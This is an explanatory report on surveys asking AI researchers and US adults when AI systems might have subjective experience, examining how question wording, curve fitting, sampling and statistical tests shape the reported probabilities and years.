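# What surveyed AI researchers believe about whether and when AI will have subjective experience

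## The probabilities AI researchers gave and how widely they spread

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, report a survey of 582 AI researchers from May 2024. They asked each researcher one of two versions of a question about when AI systems might have subjective experience. In the survey, an AI system counted as having subjective experience if it had a single point of view from which it experienced the world, so that there was "something it is like" to be that system. Researchers given the fixed-date version estimated how likely it was that such a system would exist in 2024, 2034 and 2100. Those given the fixed-probability version named the years in which they thought that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

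In principle, the version of the question should not matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey of AI researchers, treats both versions as ways to find points on a single curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each year. Someone who gives a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 should also name 2050 when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%. In the 2024 survey, answers to the two versions agreed around the middle of the curve but differed at both ends.

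### Probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100

The fixed-date figures come from 265 researchers. They exclude the few who gave a later year a lower probability than an earlier one. Those answers are inconsistent, because the probability that AI with subjective experience has appeared by a given year can't be lower for a later year.

| Year | Median | Mean | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 12.5% | 0% to 10% |
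| 2034 | 25% | 34.0% | 5% to 60% |
| 2100 | 70% | 61.1% | 30% to 95% |

For 2024, the median (the middle answer) is 1%, and at least a quarter of the researchers answered zero. The mean is 12.5% because a minority gave much larger answers, and more than three quarters of the researchers gave a figure below it. The published quartiles imply that the highest quarter of answers averaged roughly 39% to 49%. Almost none of the researchers therefore held a view close to the mean. Most thought it close to impossible that an AI system with subjective experience existed in May 2024, while a sizeable minority thought it a real possibility.

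For subjective experience by 2100, the mean estimate is no longer above the median but nine points below it, because a long tail of sceptical answers pulls it down. A quarter of the researchers gave a probability of 30% or less, and another quarter gave 95% or more.

The researchers disagreed too widely about 2100 for their median of 70% to represent a shared, moderate leaning towards yes. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 34.5 points. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so the researchers' answers must have piled up towards the two ends of the scale. The same is true, less strongly, of their answers for 2034, which had a standard deviation of 31.7 points.

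The 95% confidence interval around the mean for 2100 is 57% to 65%. It measures how precisely a sample of this size estimates the average answer, not how much respondents agreed. With enough respondents, the interval would be extremely narrow even if half of them said 0% and half said 100%.

### Years for 10%, 50% and 90%

| Probability | Median year | Quartiles | Mean year | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
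| 10% | 2030 | 2027 to 2050 | 2059 | 244 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2034 to 2100 | 2101 | 244 |
| 90% | 2100 | 2050 to 2175 | 2254 | 239 |

A quarter of the surveyed AI researchers expected at least a 50% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034, ten years after the survey, while another quarter didn't expect the chance to reach 50% before 2100.

The mean years are useless as a summary. All three fall later than the upper quartile because respondents could type any year into a text box, and a few entered dates many centuries away. Even after Dreksler and colleagues discarded every year of 9999 or later, the standard deviation for the 90% year was 515 years. Discarding those years probably explains why the 90% row has five fewer respondents than the others. This removes the most sceptical answers, but losing five out of 244 can hardly change the median.

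### The chance that it never happens

Whichever version they saw, all the researchers were then asked how likely it is that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist. The 520 who answered gave a median of 10% and a mean of 28.7%, and their answers were lopsided in the same way as those for 2024. At least a quarter gave 1% or less, and at least a quarter gave 50% or more.

The researchers also rated their confidence in these estimates from 0 to 100. The mean was 52 and the median 51, with quartiles at 30 and about 74. The typical rating was therefore near "somewhat confident", the middle of seven labels. These ratings are a little hard to interpret, since a person can be quite sure that 50% is the right probability, but they are some evidence that the forecasts were not firm convictions.

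Do the "never" estimates fit with the forecasts? For anyone with coherent views, the chance that such a system appears by 2100, the chance that it appears later and the chance that it never appears must add up to 100%. The supplement to the paper makes a check possible, though Dreksler and colleagues do not carry it out; the sums that follow are arithmetic on their published figures. They report that researchers' answers for 2100 exceeded the same people's "never" estimates by 34.35 points on average. The mean for 2100 was 61.12%, so the mean "never" estimate in the fixed-date group must have been 26.77%. Their comparisons for 2024 and 2034 lead to the same number. Then:

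61.1% (by 2100) + 26.8% (never) = 87.9%, which leaves about 12% for "after 2100".

That remainder is sensible. If the first two figures had added up to more than 100%, many respondents would have had to be contradicting themselves. But the check uses averages, so some individuals' answers may have added up to more than 100% and others' to less. It also treats "exists in 2100" as if it meant "has appeared by 2100". And it works only with means. Subtracting the medians (70% and 10%) from 100% would leave 20%, which is meaningless because the researcher who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

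### Why some researchers had no year to give

A researcher's "never" estimate can leave the fixed-probability question without a coherent answer. If a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience, her probability that one will have it by any given year can't exceed 70%, so there is no year in which it reaches 90%. More generally, anyone who gives "never" more than 10% has no coherent year for 90%, and anyone who gives it more than 50% has none for 50% either.

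The median "never" estimate was 10% and the upper quartile was 50%, so the first problem could affect up to half of the researchers and the second up to a quarter. The answer box accepted only years from 1950 onwards, and the question about "never" came afterwards. A sceptic could enter an extremely distant year or a round one such as 2100 or 2200. The extremely distant years would explain some of the outliers.

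This affects the three median years unequally. A researcher with no valid 50% year would most likely have typed a late one, and how late doesn't matter, because a median depends only on which side of it each answer falls. The 50% median of 2050 therefore still holds. At 90%, up to half the group may have had no valid year, so the median of 2100 depends heavily on what they happened to type. The fixed-date question avoids this problem because a convinced sceptic can enter zero for all three dates.

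### How the fitted distributions were made

One group answered in percentages and the other in years. To compare them, Dreksler and colleagues computed a fitted distribution for each respondent, which is a smooth probability curve over years that passes through that person's three answers. They first excluded incoherent answers, years of 9999 or later, and anyone left with fewer than three usable points. This left 1,223 people, some of them members of the US public, whom the team had asked the same questions. For each person, they tried four families of curve in a fixed order and kept the first that passed an accuracy test.

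| Order | Family of curve | Required accuracy | Respondents fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metalog | within 1 year | 812 |
| 2 | Johnson quantile-parameterized (fixed-probability answers only) | within 1 year | 18 |
| 3 | Mixture of three skew-normal curves | within 1 percentage point | 90 |
| 4 | Shifted log-normal | within 1 year | 194 |
| | No family passed | | 109 |

The metalog, a very flexible curve that takes its shape from the stated points, fit the answers of two thirds of the respondents well enough. A curve from the first, second or fourth family passed if it put each stated probability within a year of the stated date. A skew-normal mixture passed if its probability at each stated date was within one percentage point of the stated one. All analyses that use the curves exclude the 109 respondents (8.9%) for whom every family failed.

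In its preregistration, an analysis plan filed in advance, the team had originally named simpler families of distributions, such as the Gamma, which earlier surveys of this kind had used. The team had good reason to change the plan. A Gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two points but will usually miss the third, and the published curve would then misstate what the respondent had said.

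But the change has drawbacks too. The skew-normal mixture has twelve parameters and only three answers to determine them, so many different curves would pass the test equally well. Between and beyond those answers, a curve's shape depends more on the choice of family than on the respondent. The curves also leave no probability for "never", because all four families are ordinary probability distributions over years, so every curve eventually climbs to 100%.

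Losing the 109 also seems to have raised the estimates. For the researchers' fixed-date answers, the median for 2034 is 25% as typed and 30% in the fitted curves, and the mean for 2100 rises from 61.1% to 65.9%. A curve counted only if it passed through or very near the typed answers, so most of this rise must come from losing the 109, who had evidently given lower probabilities than the rest.

### Where the two versions part

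The researchers' fitted curves, read off at the same years for both versions, look like this:

| Year | Median, fixed-date | Median, fixed-probability | Mean, fixed-date | Mean, fixed-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 22% | 8% | 30% | 15% |
| 2034 | 30% | 12% | 36% | 26% |
| 2050 | 49% | 50% | 49% | 52% |
| 2060 | 53% | 65% | 54% | 60% |
| 2100 | 71% | 90% | 66% | 77% |
| 2200 | 87% | 99% | 76% | 90% |

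The fixed-date group gave higher probabilities than the fixed-probability group for dates before about 2050 and lower ones for later dates. Its median was 18 points higher for 2034 and 19 points lower for 2100. Around 2050, the two groups' answers were nearly identical.

This pattern already appears in the answers respondents typed, so curve fitting did not create it. At least a quarter of the fixed-date group gave a probability of 10% or more for the present year, 2024. If the fixed-probability group had held the same views, at least a quarter of its members would have named 2024 or earlier as the year the probability reaches 10%, but that group's lower quartile was 2027. At least half of the fixed-probability group named 2100 or earlier as the year the probability reaches 90%, while fewer than half of the fixed-date group gave 2100 a probability of at least 90%.

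The most likely explanation is that the two questions restrict answers differently. Respondents who have to name a year for 10% and a year for 90% must give answers that form a curve starting low and ending high. The fixed-date question has no such restriction, and many respondents' answers to it formed flatter curves, some starting well above zero and some levelling off far below 90%.

The "never" estimates support this reading. The fixed-date group gave "never" an average probability of 26.8%, and the average across all 520 researchers was 28.7%, so the others, nearly all from the fixed-probability group, must have averaged about 31%. They were no less sceptical that AI will ever have subjective experience. Yet their fitted curves reach a mean of 90% by 2200, which leaves 10% for "never" and all later dates combined. Some strong sceptics may have dropped out in the fitting, but it would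 take a great many to explain a gap that large. More plausibly, the question led people to name years they did not quite believe in.

Dreksler and colleagues tested for a difference between the versions and found none (p = .882). They took the year in which each respondent's curve reaches 50%, ranked these years across both groups, and checked whether one group tended to rank later. This method, a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, suits data with extreme outliers. But it compares the curves only at 50%, where the versions happen to agree. Two researchers would get the same rank if one's curve passed through 10% in 2030, 50% in 2050 and 90% in 2100, and the other's through 30% in 2034, 50% in 2050 and 70% in 2100.

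The team had preregistered a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two distributions. They replaced it with a Wilcoxon test and label that comparison exploratory. The p value of .882 is thus fair evidence that the version did not shift the 50% year, but it has no bearing on 2034 or 2100.

In earlier surveys, the version of the question also affected forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found this effect in every forecast it covered, and noted that forecasting research had not clearly shown which version is more accurate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey about human-level machine intelligence, found that fixed-probability questions produced timelines 57% shorter. For subjective experience, the curve gets steeper but its centre stays in the same place.

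### Which figures to quote

The surveyed researchers' median probability that AI with subjective experience would exist was 1% by 2024 (quartiles 0% and 10%), 25% by 2034 (5% and 60%) and 70% by 2100 (30% and 95%). These fixed-date medians are the safest figures to use, provided the quartiles are included, because they come directly from the researchers' answers rather than from a fitted curve. The scale ran from 0 to 100, so researchers who thought it would never happen could answer 0, and no single answer could distort the result.

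The median year of 2050 for a 50% chance is nearly as reliable, since both versions produce it by different methods. It should also be reported with its quartiles, 2034 and 2100. The median of 10% for "never" should be reported with either the mean of 29% or the upper quartile of 50%, because the median alone doesn't show that a quarter of researchers gave at least a 50% chance that no such system will ever exist.

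The figures to avoid are those that depend on the far end of the fixed-probability question. One is 2100 as the year of 90% likelihood. A less obvious one is the 90% median probability for 2100, which Dreksler and colleagues get by pooling the fitted curves of all the researchers. The researchers who gave a probability for that year directly had a median of 70%.

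## How far wording, sampling and date affect the answers

### A question that seems to bring the date forward

Before making their forecasts, 570 of the AI researchers answered a simpler question about eight mental capacities, including subjective experience. For each one, Dreksler and colleagues asked for the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have it. The only options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never".

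| Capacity | 2024 | 2034 | 2100 or later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 40% | 48% | 11% | 1% |
| Perception and awareness | 41% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Motivation and action | 26% | 44% | 24% | 6% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 42% | 29% | 12% |
| Self-awareness | 8% | 37% | 41% | 14% |
| Valenced experience | 11% | 31% | 36% | 21% |
| Free will | 10% | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Emotions | 6% | 29% | 38% | 26% |

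On this question, 59% of researchers thought AI with subjective experience would more likely than not exist by 2034. This is hard to reconcile with the forecasts. The fixed-date group's median probability for 2034 was 25%, but it would have been above 50% if 59% of that group had put the chance above 50%. The fixed-probability group's median year for a 50% chance was 2050, so at most half of that group can have named 2034 or earlier.

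The most likely cause is the gap in the options. A researcher who expects the chance to pass 50% in 2045 has no accurate answer to choose. If she reads the question literally, she should choose "2100 or later", but 2034 is much closer to her estimate.

The fixed-probability answers allow a rough test. Suppose every researcher chose the option nearest to the year in which their own probability reaches 50%. Anyone whose year fell before 2067 would choose 2024 or 2034. At least half of the fixed-probability group named 2050 or earlier, and the upper quartile was 2100, so this rounding would put between 50% and 75% of researchers in the first two options. The actual figure of 59% is within that range, so the missing option could explain the whole discrepancy without anyone having changed their mind.

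Only 12% chose "never", but a quarter of researchers later gave at least a 50% chance that no such system will ever exist. The instructions may explain this difference, though rounding doesn't. They reserved "never" for people who thought an AI system would never have the capacity, so someone evenly split could reasonably have picked "2100 or later".

The definition also changed between the two questions. Before the earlier question, researchers had seen only a short description of subjective experience, as having "experiences that feel like something from a single point of view". Before the later one, they saw a fuller definition with examples, including pleasure and pain. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that drawing attention to such feelings makes people more sceptical. In support, they point to the later dates researchers gave for valenced experience (experience that feels good or bad)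 and emotions. 42% of researchers thought AI would more likely than not have valenced experience by 2034, compared with 35% for emotions and 59% for subjective experience. The same people chose from the same options each time, so rounding is unlikely to explain these differences.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Valenced experience is one kind of subjective experience, so a consistent respondent must give it the same date as subjective experience in general or a later one. The fuller definition mentions pleasure and pain only as examples, and an AI system that could see but felt neither would still qualify. The team did not give different definitions to randomly chosen halves of the sample, so we can't tell whether the examples lowered the forecasts. The definition may have had some effect, but the gap in the options is enough to make the 59% unreliable as a forecast for 2034.

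### Suffering and consciousness

Near the end of the survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of the researchers about "suffering sentient AI systems", meaning advanced AI systems able to experience pain and suffering. Of these researchers, 67% said such systems could become reality at some point. The median probability they gave that one existed in 2024 was 0%, and three quarters of the answers were below 3%. For 2100, the median was 40%, with quartiles at 10% and 70%.

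The median probability given for AI with subjective experience by 2100 was 70%, compared with 40% for AI that can suffer. These answers are compatible because suffering requires subjective experience, but a system could have subjective experience without being able to suffer. The means were 61% and 41%, which imply roughly a two-in-three chance that some AI system can suffer in 2100 if any has subjective experience by then. That ratio is only a rough guide, since the two means come from different sets of respondents and the wording of the later question began by mentioning risk management. For AI suffering, the 40% is the more relevant figure.

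Some researchers evidently did not take the wording literally. Of the 254, 83 said there was no possibility of suffering AI at any point in the future. Yet the lower quartile for 2100 was 10%, so at most about 63 people gave a lower figure. If the same people answered both parts, at least 20 ruled such systems out and also gave them a chance of 10% or more.

Philosophers commonly define consciousness as subjective experience, but many of the respondents did not, so the main results are not necessarily forecasts of AI consciousness. At the start of the survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked 197 researchers which of the eight capacities consciousness requires. Only 53% included subjective experience, while 79% included self-awareness. Researchers also expected self-awareness to arrive later than subjective experience, so a survey about "AI consciousness" might well have produced later dates.

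This problem affects the forecasting questions less than it might have, because they used the term "subjective experience" throughout and respondents could read the full definition by moving the cursor over the words. The 53% comes from before anyone had seen that definition, so it doesn't show that half of the researchers misunderstood what they were forecasting, only that "consciousness" is a bad substitute for the term they were given.

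### Who replied

Dreksler and colleagues emailed a random selection of researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation reached 9,407 people, and 582 of them (6.2%) completed at least the first question.

A response rate this low leaves a lot of room for error, but it does not show that there is any. What matters is whether the people who replied think differently from those who didn't:

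bias in the average = (1 − response rate) × (average of those who replied − average of those who did not)

With a response rate of 6.2%, the first factor is 0.938, so the result is biased by almost the full difference between those who replied and those who did not. Suppose those who did not reply would have given an average probability of 51% for 2100, ten points lower than those who did. The average for everyone invited would then be about 52%, well outside the 95% confidence interval of 57% to 65%. If the two groups had the same views, the second factor would be zero and the low response rate would not bias the result.

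Opinions about subjective experience can have had little influence on who opened the survey, because the invitation said only that it was about AI. Payment worth 50 US dollars also gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply, as well as those with strong opinions about machine minds.

The survey's subject could still have influenced who stayed, since the first questions were about minds. Of the 582 people counted as starting, 520 answered the question about AI never having subjective experience, so losses after the first question were modest. The count excludes anyone who left before completing the first question. A neutral invitation also could not prevent every other kind of imbalance. For example, PhD students were 42% of those who stated an academic position, and the $50 payment may have attracted them more than it attracted professors.

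The sample is a poor guide to opinion at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. About 78% of respondents worked in academia and 17.5% in industry. The 94 industry respondents came from companies of every kind, and about half of them would have seen the fixed-date version. Even if that half had all worked at frontier laboratories, the margin of error on their mean for 2100 would be around ten points either way. The sampling list also left out anyone who builds models but did not publish at these venues in 2022. Dreksler and colleagues recommend a separate survey of frontier developers.

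### Heavier users gave earlier dates

Researchers who used generative AI more often tended to expect AI to have subjective experience sooner. The table gives the years in which the probability they gave reached 50%, taken from typed answers in the fixed-probability group and from fitted curves in the fixed-date group. It leaves out two people who had never used such tools.

| Use of generative AI | Median year | Quartiles | n |
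|---|---|---|---|
| Tried once or twice, not now | 2088 | 2034 to 2100 | 27 |
| Every few months | 2055 | 2041 to 2100 | 19 |
| About once a month | 2050 | 2034 to 2100 | 44 |
| About once a week | 2050 | 2034 to 2100 | 93 |
| About once a day | 2048 | 2034 to 2099 | 92 |
| More than once a day | 2043 | 2030 to 2066 | 151 |

The pattern is only suggestive. Dreksler and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They tested five personal characteristics against many answers without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. They also warn against relying on the size of the regression estimate, because a few extremely distant years distort it. The medians avoid that problem, but the groups overlap heavily and the group of least frequent users is small.

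The direction of cause is also unknown. Using a chatbot many times a day might make machine experience seem more plausible, or people who already expect a lot from AI might use it more. The link matters little as a source of sampling error, because even if keen users were heavily overrepresented, the typical weekly user still gave 2050, the same as the median in the main results.

### What specialists expected

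AI researchers know how the systems work, but few of them study consciousness. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people similar questions in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

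| | AI researchers, 2024 | Specialists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Around the time of the survey | 1% (2024) | 4.5% (by 2025) |
| Medium term | 25% (2034) | 20% (by 2030), 40% (by 2040) |
| End of the century | 70% (2100) | 65% (by 2100) |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |

These medians are very close, and the mean probabilities for "never" are closer still. The specialists gave a mean probability of 70.7% that digital minds will ever be created, which leaves 29.3% for "never", compared with the AI researchers' 28.7%. The specialists' answers to that question varied less, with a standard deviation of 21 points compared with 33 for the researchers.

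The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups were forecasting different things. Caviola and Saad counted any computer system with subjective experience, including a simulation of a brain, which broadens the definition. But they also told participants to consider only systems with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a typical human's, which narrows it. An AI system with faint, insect-like experience would count in the 2024 survey but not in Caviola and Saad's. Nobody knows how far these two differences offset each other.

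Recruitment also differed. Caviola and Saad found participants through digital minds research groups, professional contacts and similar networks, and they warn that the sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median probability for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI group, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. A different mix of specialists would have given a different overall median. Caviola and Saad refer readers to the 2024 survey for a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers.

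### Answers from May 2024

The AI researchers replied before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Their 25% estimate for 2034 was a forecast ten years ahead, and it doesn't show what they think today. People still use it because they have nothing more recent. For example, *The Sentience Readiness Index* (March 2026), a paper on how well countries are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, cites this survey and Caviola and Saad's when it describes forecasts.

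A repeat of the survey might not produce higher numbers. Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks an AI system could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience. Of the researchers, 70% said that developing an important new scientific theory would not require it, and 77% said the same of chatting online without being recognised as an AI. A researcher with those views could see AI systems do both and still have no reason to change her estimate.

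The link with AI use suggests the opposite, if using the tools changes people's minds. One of Caviola and Saad's participants wrote that before large language models, people expected digital minds to arrive before AI that matches humans at almost all economically valuable work, and now they expect the reverse. The participant suggested that people may have good reasons for this, or may raise the bar for consciousness whenever AI reaches it. Only a new survey with the same wording could show which way opinion among AI researchers has moved.

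### Why nobody can score these forecasts

A forecast about what AI can do can eventually be checked. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that an AI system will win a particular contest by 2034. At the deadline, anyone can look up the result and calculate a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and this forecaster gets 0.06 if no AI system has won and 0.56 if one has. Over many forecasts, such scores show whose probabilities deserve trust.

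Forecasts about subjective experience can't yet be scored because the outcome is unknown. This applies even to the estimates for 2024, which were about the month in which researchers gave them. A researcher who answered 1% has a squared error of 0.0001 if no AI system had subjective experience at the time and 0.98 if one did. More than two years later, there is still no agreed way to determine which figure is correct.

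The researchers were only mildly hopeful that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked them to suppose that a system developed in the next decades did have it, and to estimate how likely it is that people could recognise this. The median answer among the 530 who responded was 60%, with quartiles at 30% and 80%. Someone who holds both median views, a 70% chance of such a system by 2100 and a 60% chance that people could recognise it, would give a 42% chance to a system that people can recognise and 28% to one that they can't. The question leaves out the chance that people will see experience in a system that has none.

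*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an assessment of consciousness can depend on theory. It describes a system at five levels: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its interaction with an environment. Theories of consciousness differ on which level is critical. The paper's model combines an assessor's confidence that each level is critical with evidence about the system's features at that level to produce a single probability.

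For current language models, the estimated probability of consciousness runs from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assessor's assumptions. Chandaria and colleagues stress that these figures illustrate how sensitive their model is to those assumptions and are not an empirical range. The result depends as much on the confidence placed in each level as on the reading of the evidence, so two people could agree on everything a language model does and how it works and still reach very different probabilities.

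*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which describes another attempt to turn competing theories into probabilities, traces uncertainty about AI consciousness to a lack of consensus about what consciousness is based on. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science cannot currently settle the question, since researchers are still unsure whether even some humans are conscious, such as patients with disorders of consciousness.

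Testing the AI systems of 2034 will not be enough to score the forecasts for that year, because the scorer would first have to choose a theory of subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues accept much of this and regard the forecasts as more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting what AI will become.

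## How the US public answered the same questions

Dreksler and colleagues asked 825 US adults the same forecasting questions. The adults were recruited online to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Their forecasts were close to those of the AI researchers.

| Question | Public, median | Public, quartiles | Researchers, median | Researchers, quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
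| Probability for 2024 | 5% | 0% to 25% | 1% | 0% to 10% |
| Probability for 2034 | 30% | 6.5% to 60% | 25% | 5% to 60% |
| Probability for 2100 | 60% | 24% to 95% | 70% | 30% to 95% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2027 to 2046 | 2030 | 2027 to 2050 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2034 to 2100 | 2050 | 2034 to 2100 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2075 | 2040 to 2150 | 2100 | 2050 to 2175 |

Forecasts varied far more within each group than between the two groups. For 2034, the medians are five points apart, but the middle half of answers spans more than 53 points among the public and 55 among researchers.

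This similarity is a little surprising because, as Dreksler and colleagues note, the public generally gave earlier dates than technical experts in previous surveys about other kinds of advanced AI. The public also had much less experience with the technology, with 41% using generative AI at least once a week, compared with 77% of the researchers. Researchers who used it more gave earlier dates, but the public sample showed no significant link of this kind.

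The largest gap in years is in the last row, where the public seems more optimistic by 25 years. This figure is even less reliable than the researchers' 90% year because at least half of the public gave "never" a chance of 25% or more, so most of them probably had no valid year to enter.

### What the tests show

Dreksler and colleagues compared the two groups with the same ranking test they used for the two versions of the question, and found no significant difference (p = .383). If the two groups held the same views, chance alone would produce a gap in ranks at least this large about 38% of the time. This comparison is also exploratory and covers only the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI having subjective experience.

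They also ran a separate t-test, which compares two averages, on each survey question. Including questions about policy and moral status, this came to 80 tests. At the usual threshold of .05, 80 comparisons between identical groups would produce about four false alarms on average. The team therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which works as follows:

1. Sort the p values from smallest to largest.
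2. Multiply the smallest by 80, the next by 79, the next by 78, and so on.
3. Go down the list until a result reaches .05. That difference and all those after it count as not significant.

Of the 80 differences, 36 remained significant after the correction, but none of these concerned the six forecasts in the table above. Among those forecasts, the year of a 50% chance had the smallest p value, .005. That p value was 41st on the list, so the correction multiplied it by 40, giving .200.

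The p value of .005 is odd, since both medians are 2050. The t-test compares means, and a few members of the public entered extremely distant years, which raised the public's mean to 2179, compared with 2101 for the researchers.

The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. For 2024, the public's mean was 16.3% and the researchers' was 12.5%, a difference with a p value of .041 before the correction and 1.000 after it. The public may well have been slightly more inclined to think that such a system already existed, but this evidence is too weak to establish that.

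### How far apart the groups could still be

A failure to find a difference is not proof that the groups agree. For 2034, the 95% confidence interval around the mean is 33% to 39% for the public and 30% to 38% for the researchers. The means are 2.1 points apart. The margin of error on that gap comes from the two standard errors, which measure how much each mean would vary from one sample to another:

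1.96 × √(1.65² + 1.95²) ≈ 5.0 points

Given these data, the public average could be anywhere from about three points below the researchers' average to seven points above it. For 2100, the same calculation gives a range from nine points below to two points above.

To show that two groups agree, a researcher has to choose the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then check that the whole interval around the measured gap falls within that limit. The public and the AI researchers would count as agreeing about 2024, 2034 and 2100 if the limit were ten points, but not about any of those years if it were five. Their average forecasts were similar, but the survey can't establish that they were the same.

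### The public was more likely to say "never"

The groups did differ on the chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. The public's median was 25% and its mean 37%, compared with 10% and 29% for the researchers. This difference remains significant after the correction (p < .001). The gap between the means is 8.4 points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The public was again very divided, with at least a quarter giving 3% or less and at least a quarter giving 70% or more.

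If the public was more sceptical, why did its forecast for 2100 hardly differ from the researchers'? The averages for people who saw the fixed-date question suggest an answer. The public's answers for 2100 exceeded the same people's "never" estimates by 20.15 points on average, so the same sums as for the researchers give:

| | By 2100 | After 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 57.6% | 5.0% | 37.4% |
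| Researchers | 61.1% | 12.1% | 26.8% |

The public gave "never" a probability about 11 points higher than the researchers did. It gave this century about four points less and later centuries about seven points less. On average, then, members of the public thought that if AI did not have subjective experience by 2100, it probably never would. The public's 5% for later centuries is only a rough figure, for the same reasons as the researchers' 12%.

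### Similar dates, different ideas

On the earlier question about eight mental capacities, the public chose "never" more often than the researchers for every one.

| Capacity | "Never", public | "Never", researchers | Already in 2024, public | Already in 2024, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 6% | 1% | 59% | 40% |
| Perception and awareness | 18% | 2% | 25% | 41% |
| Subjective experience | 24% | 12% | 18% | 17% |
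| Motivation and action | 27% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| Self-awareness | 31% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Free will | 35% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Valenced experience | 47% | 21% | 6% | 11% |
| Emotions | 52% | 26% | 5% | 6% |

Members of the public were more willing than researchers to call existing AI intelligent, but about half thought AI would never have emotions. They were also nearly twice as likely to rule out valenced experience, in which things feel good or bad, as to rule out subjective experience in general. Many evidently thought an AI system could have subjective experience without ever having the valenced kind.

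For subjective experience, the public chose "never" twice as often as the researchers, but the difference between the groups was not significant after the correction (p = .164). This is because the t-test compared average scores, with the four options scored from 1 to 4, and the public's extra "never" answers were partly offset by fewer answers of "2100 or later" and slightly more of "2024". Compared directly, the two "never" shares differ by 12 points, with a margin of error of about four, so that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

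The groups also differed about what AI could do without subjective experience. Here are the shares who thought that an AI system would need it to match a skilled human at each of the 13 tasks in the survey:

| Task | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a book that captures the human condition | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that deeply moves the viewer | 51% | 30% |
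| Compose music that evokes complex emotions | 46% | 27% |
| Teach | 38% | 23% |
| Help run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
| Develop an important scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Chat online without being recognised as an AI | 31% | 21% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
| Write a bestselling novel | 26% | 16% |
| Compose a hit song | 24% | 13% |
| Become very wealthy through financial decisions | 20% | 10% |

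Eleven of these differences are significant after the correction; the exceptions are the scientific theory and the blockbuster. Three pairs of tasks contrast commercial success with emotional depth. Among the public, 26% thought that writing a bestseller requires subjective experience, while 56% thought that writing a book that captures the human condition does. Among researchers, the figures were 16% and 34%, a smaller gap. The pattern was the same for films and music.

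Two people can therefore give the same forecast for different reasons. Suppose a member of the public and a researcher both put the chance for 2034 at 30%. He thinks good therapy requires subjective experience, so his forecast may depend on whether he expects AI to become a good therapist. She thinks a system could be an excellent therapist and experience nothing, so she must base her forecast on something else, such as a theory of consciousness. If an AI therapist worked well, he might conclude that it has experiences, or that he was wrong about what therapy requires, but her forecast needn't change. The two groups' forecasts could diverge if AI systems come to do such work well.

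### What each group thought the other believed

After giving their own forecasts, respondents guessed the median forecasts of AI experts and of the US public. Those given the fixed-date version guessed the probability for 2034, and those given the fixed-probability version guessed the year by which the chance would reach 50%.

| Who guessed | Whose answer | Guess for 2034 | Actual | Guessed 50% year | Actual |
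|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Public | 50% | 30% | 2040 | 2050 |
| Researchers | Researchers | 50% | 25% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Public | Researchers | 50% | 25% | 2035 | 2050 |
| Public | Public | 40% | 30% | 2050 | 2050 |

In both versions of the question, AI researchers and the US public each thought the other group expected AI with subjective experience sooner than that group actually did. In the fixed-date version, people also overestimated their own group's forecasts. For example, the researchers' median forecast for 2034 was 25%, but their median guess about other researchers was 50%.

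People may have guessed 50% partly because they had no idea. This would also explain why both groups guessed their own median year correctly when asked for a year instead. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't tell whether the errors come from the form of the question or from beliefs about this subject.

The US public and AI researchers gave similar estimates of the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034, averaging 36% and 34%. The researchers had expected a larger difference. On average, they guessed 53% for the public and 44% for other researchers.

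### Why other surveys of the public look so different

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports three surveys of US adults, one from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. The median forecast was that sentient AI was five years away, or 2028 if counted from 2023. That is more than two decades before the public's median year for a 50% chance in the 2024 survey.

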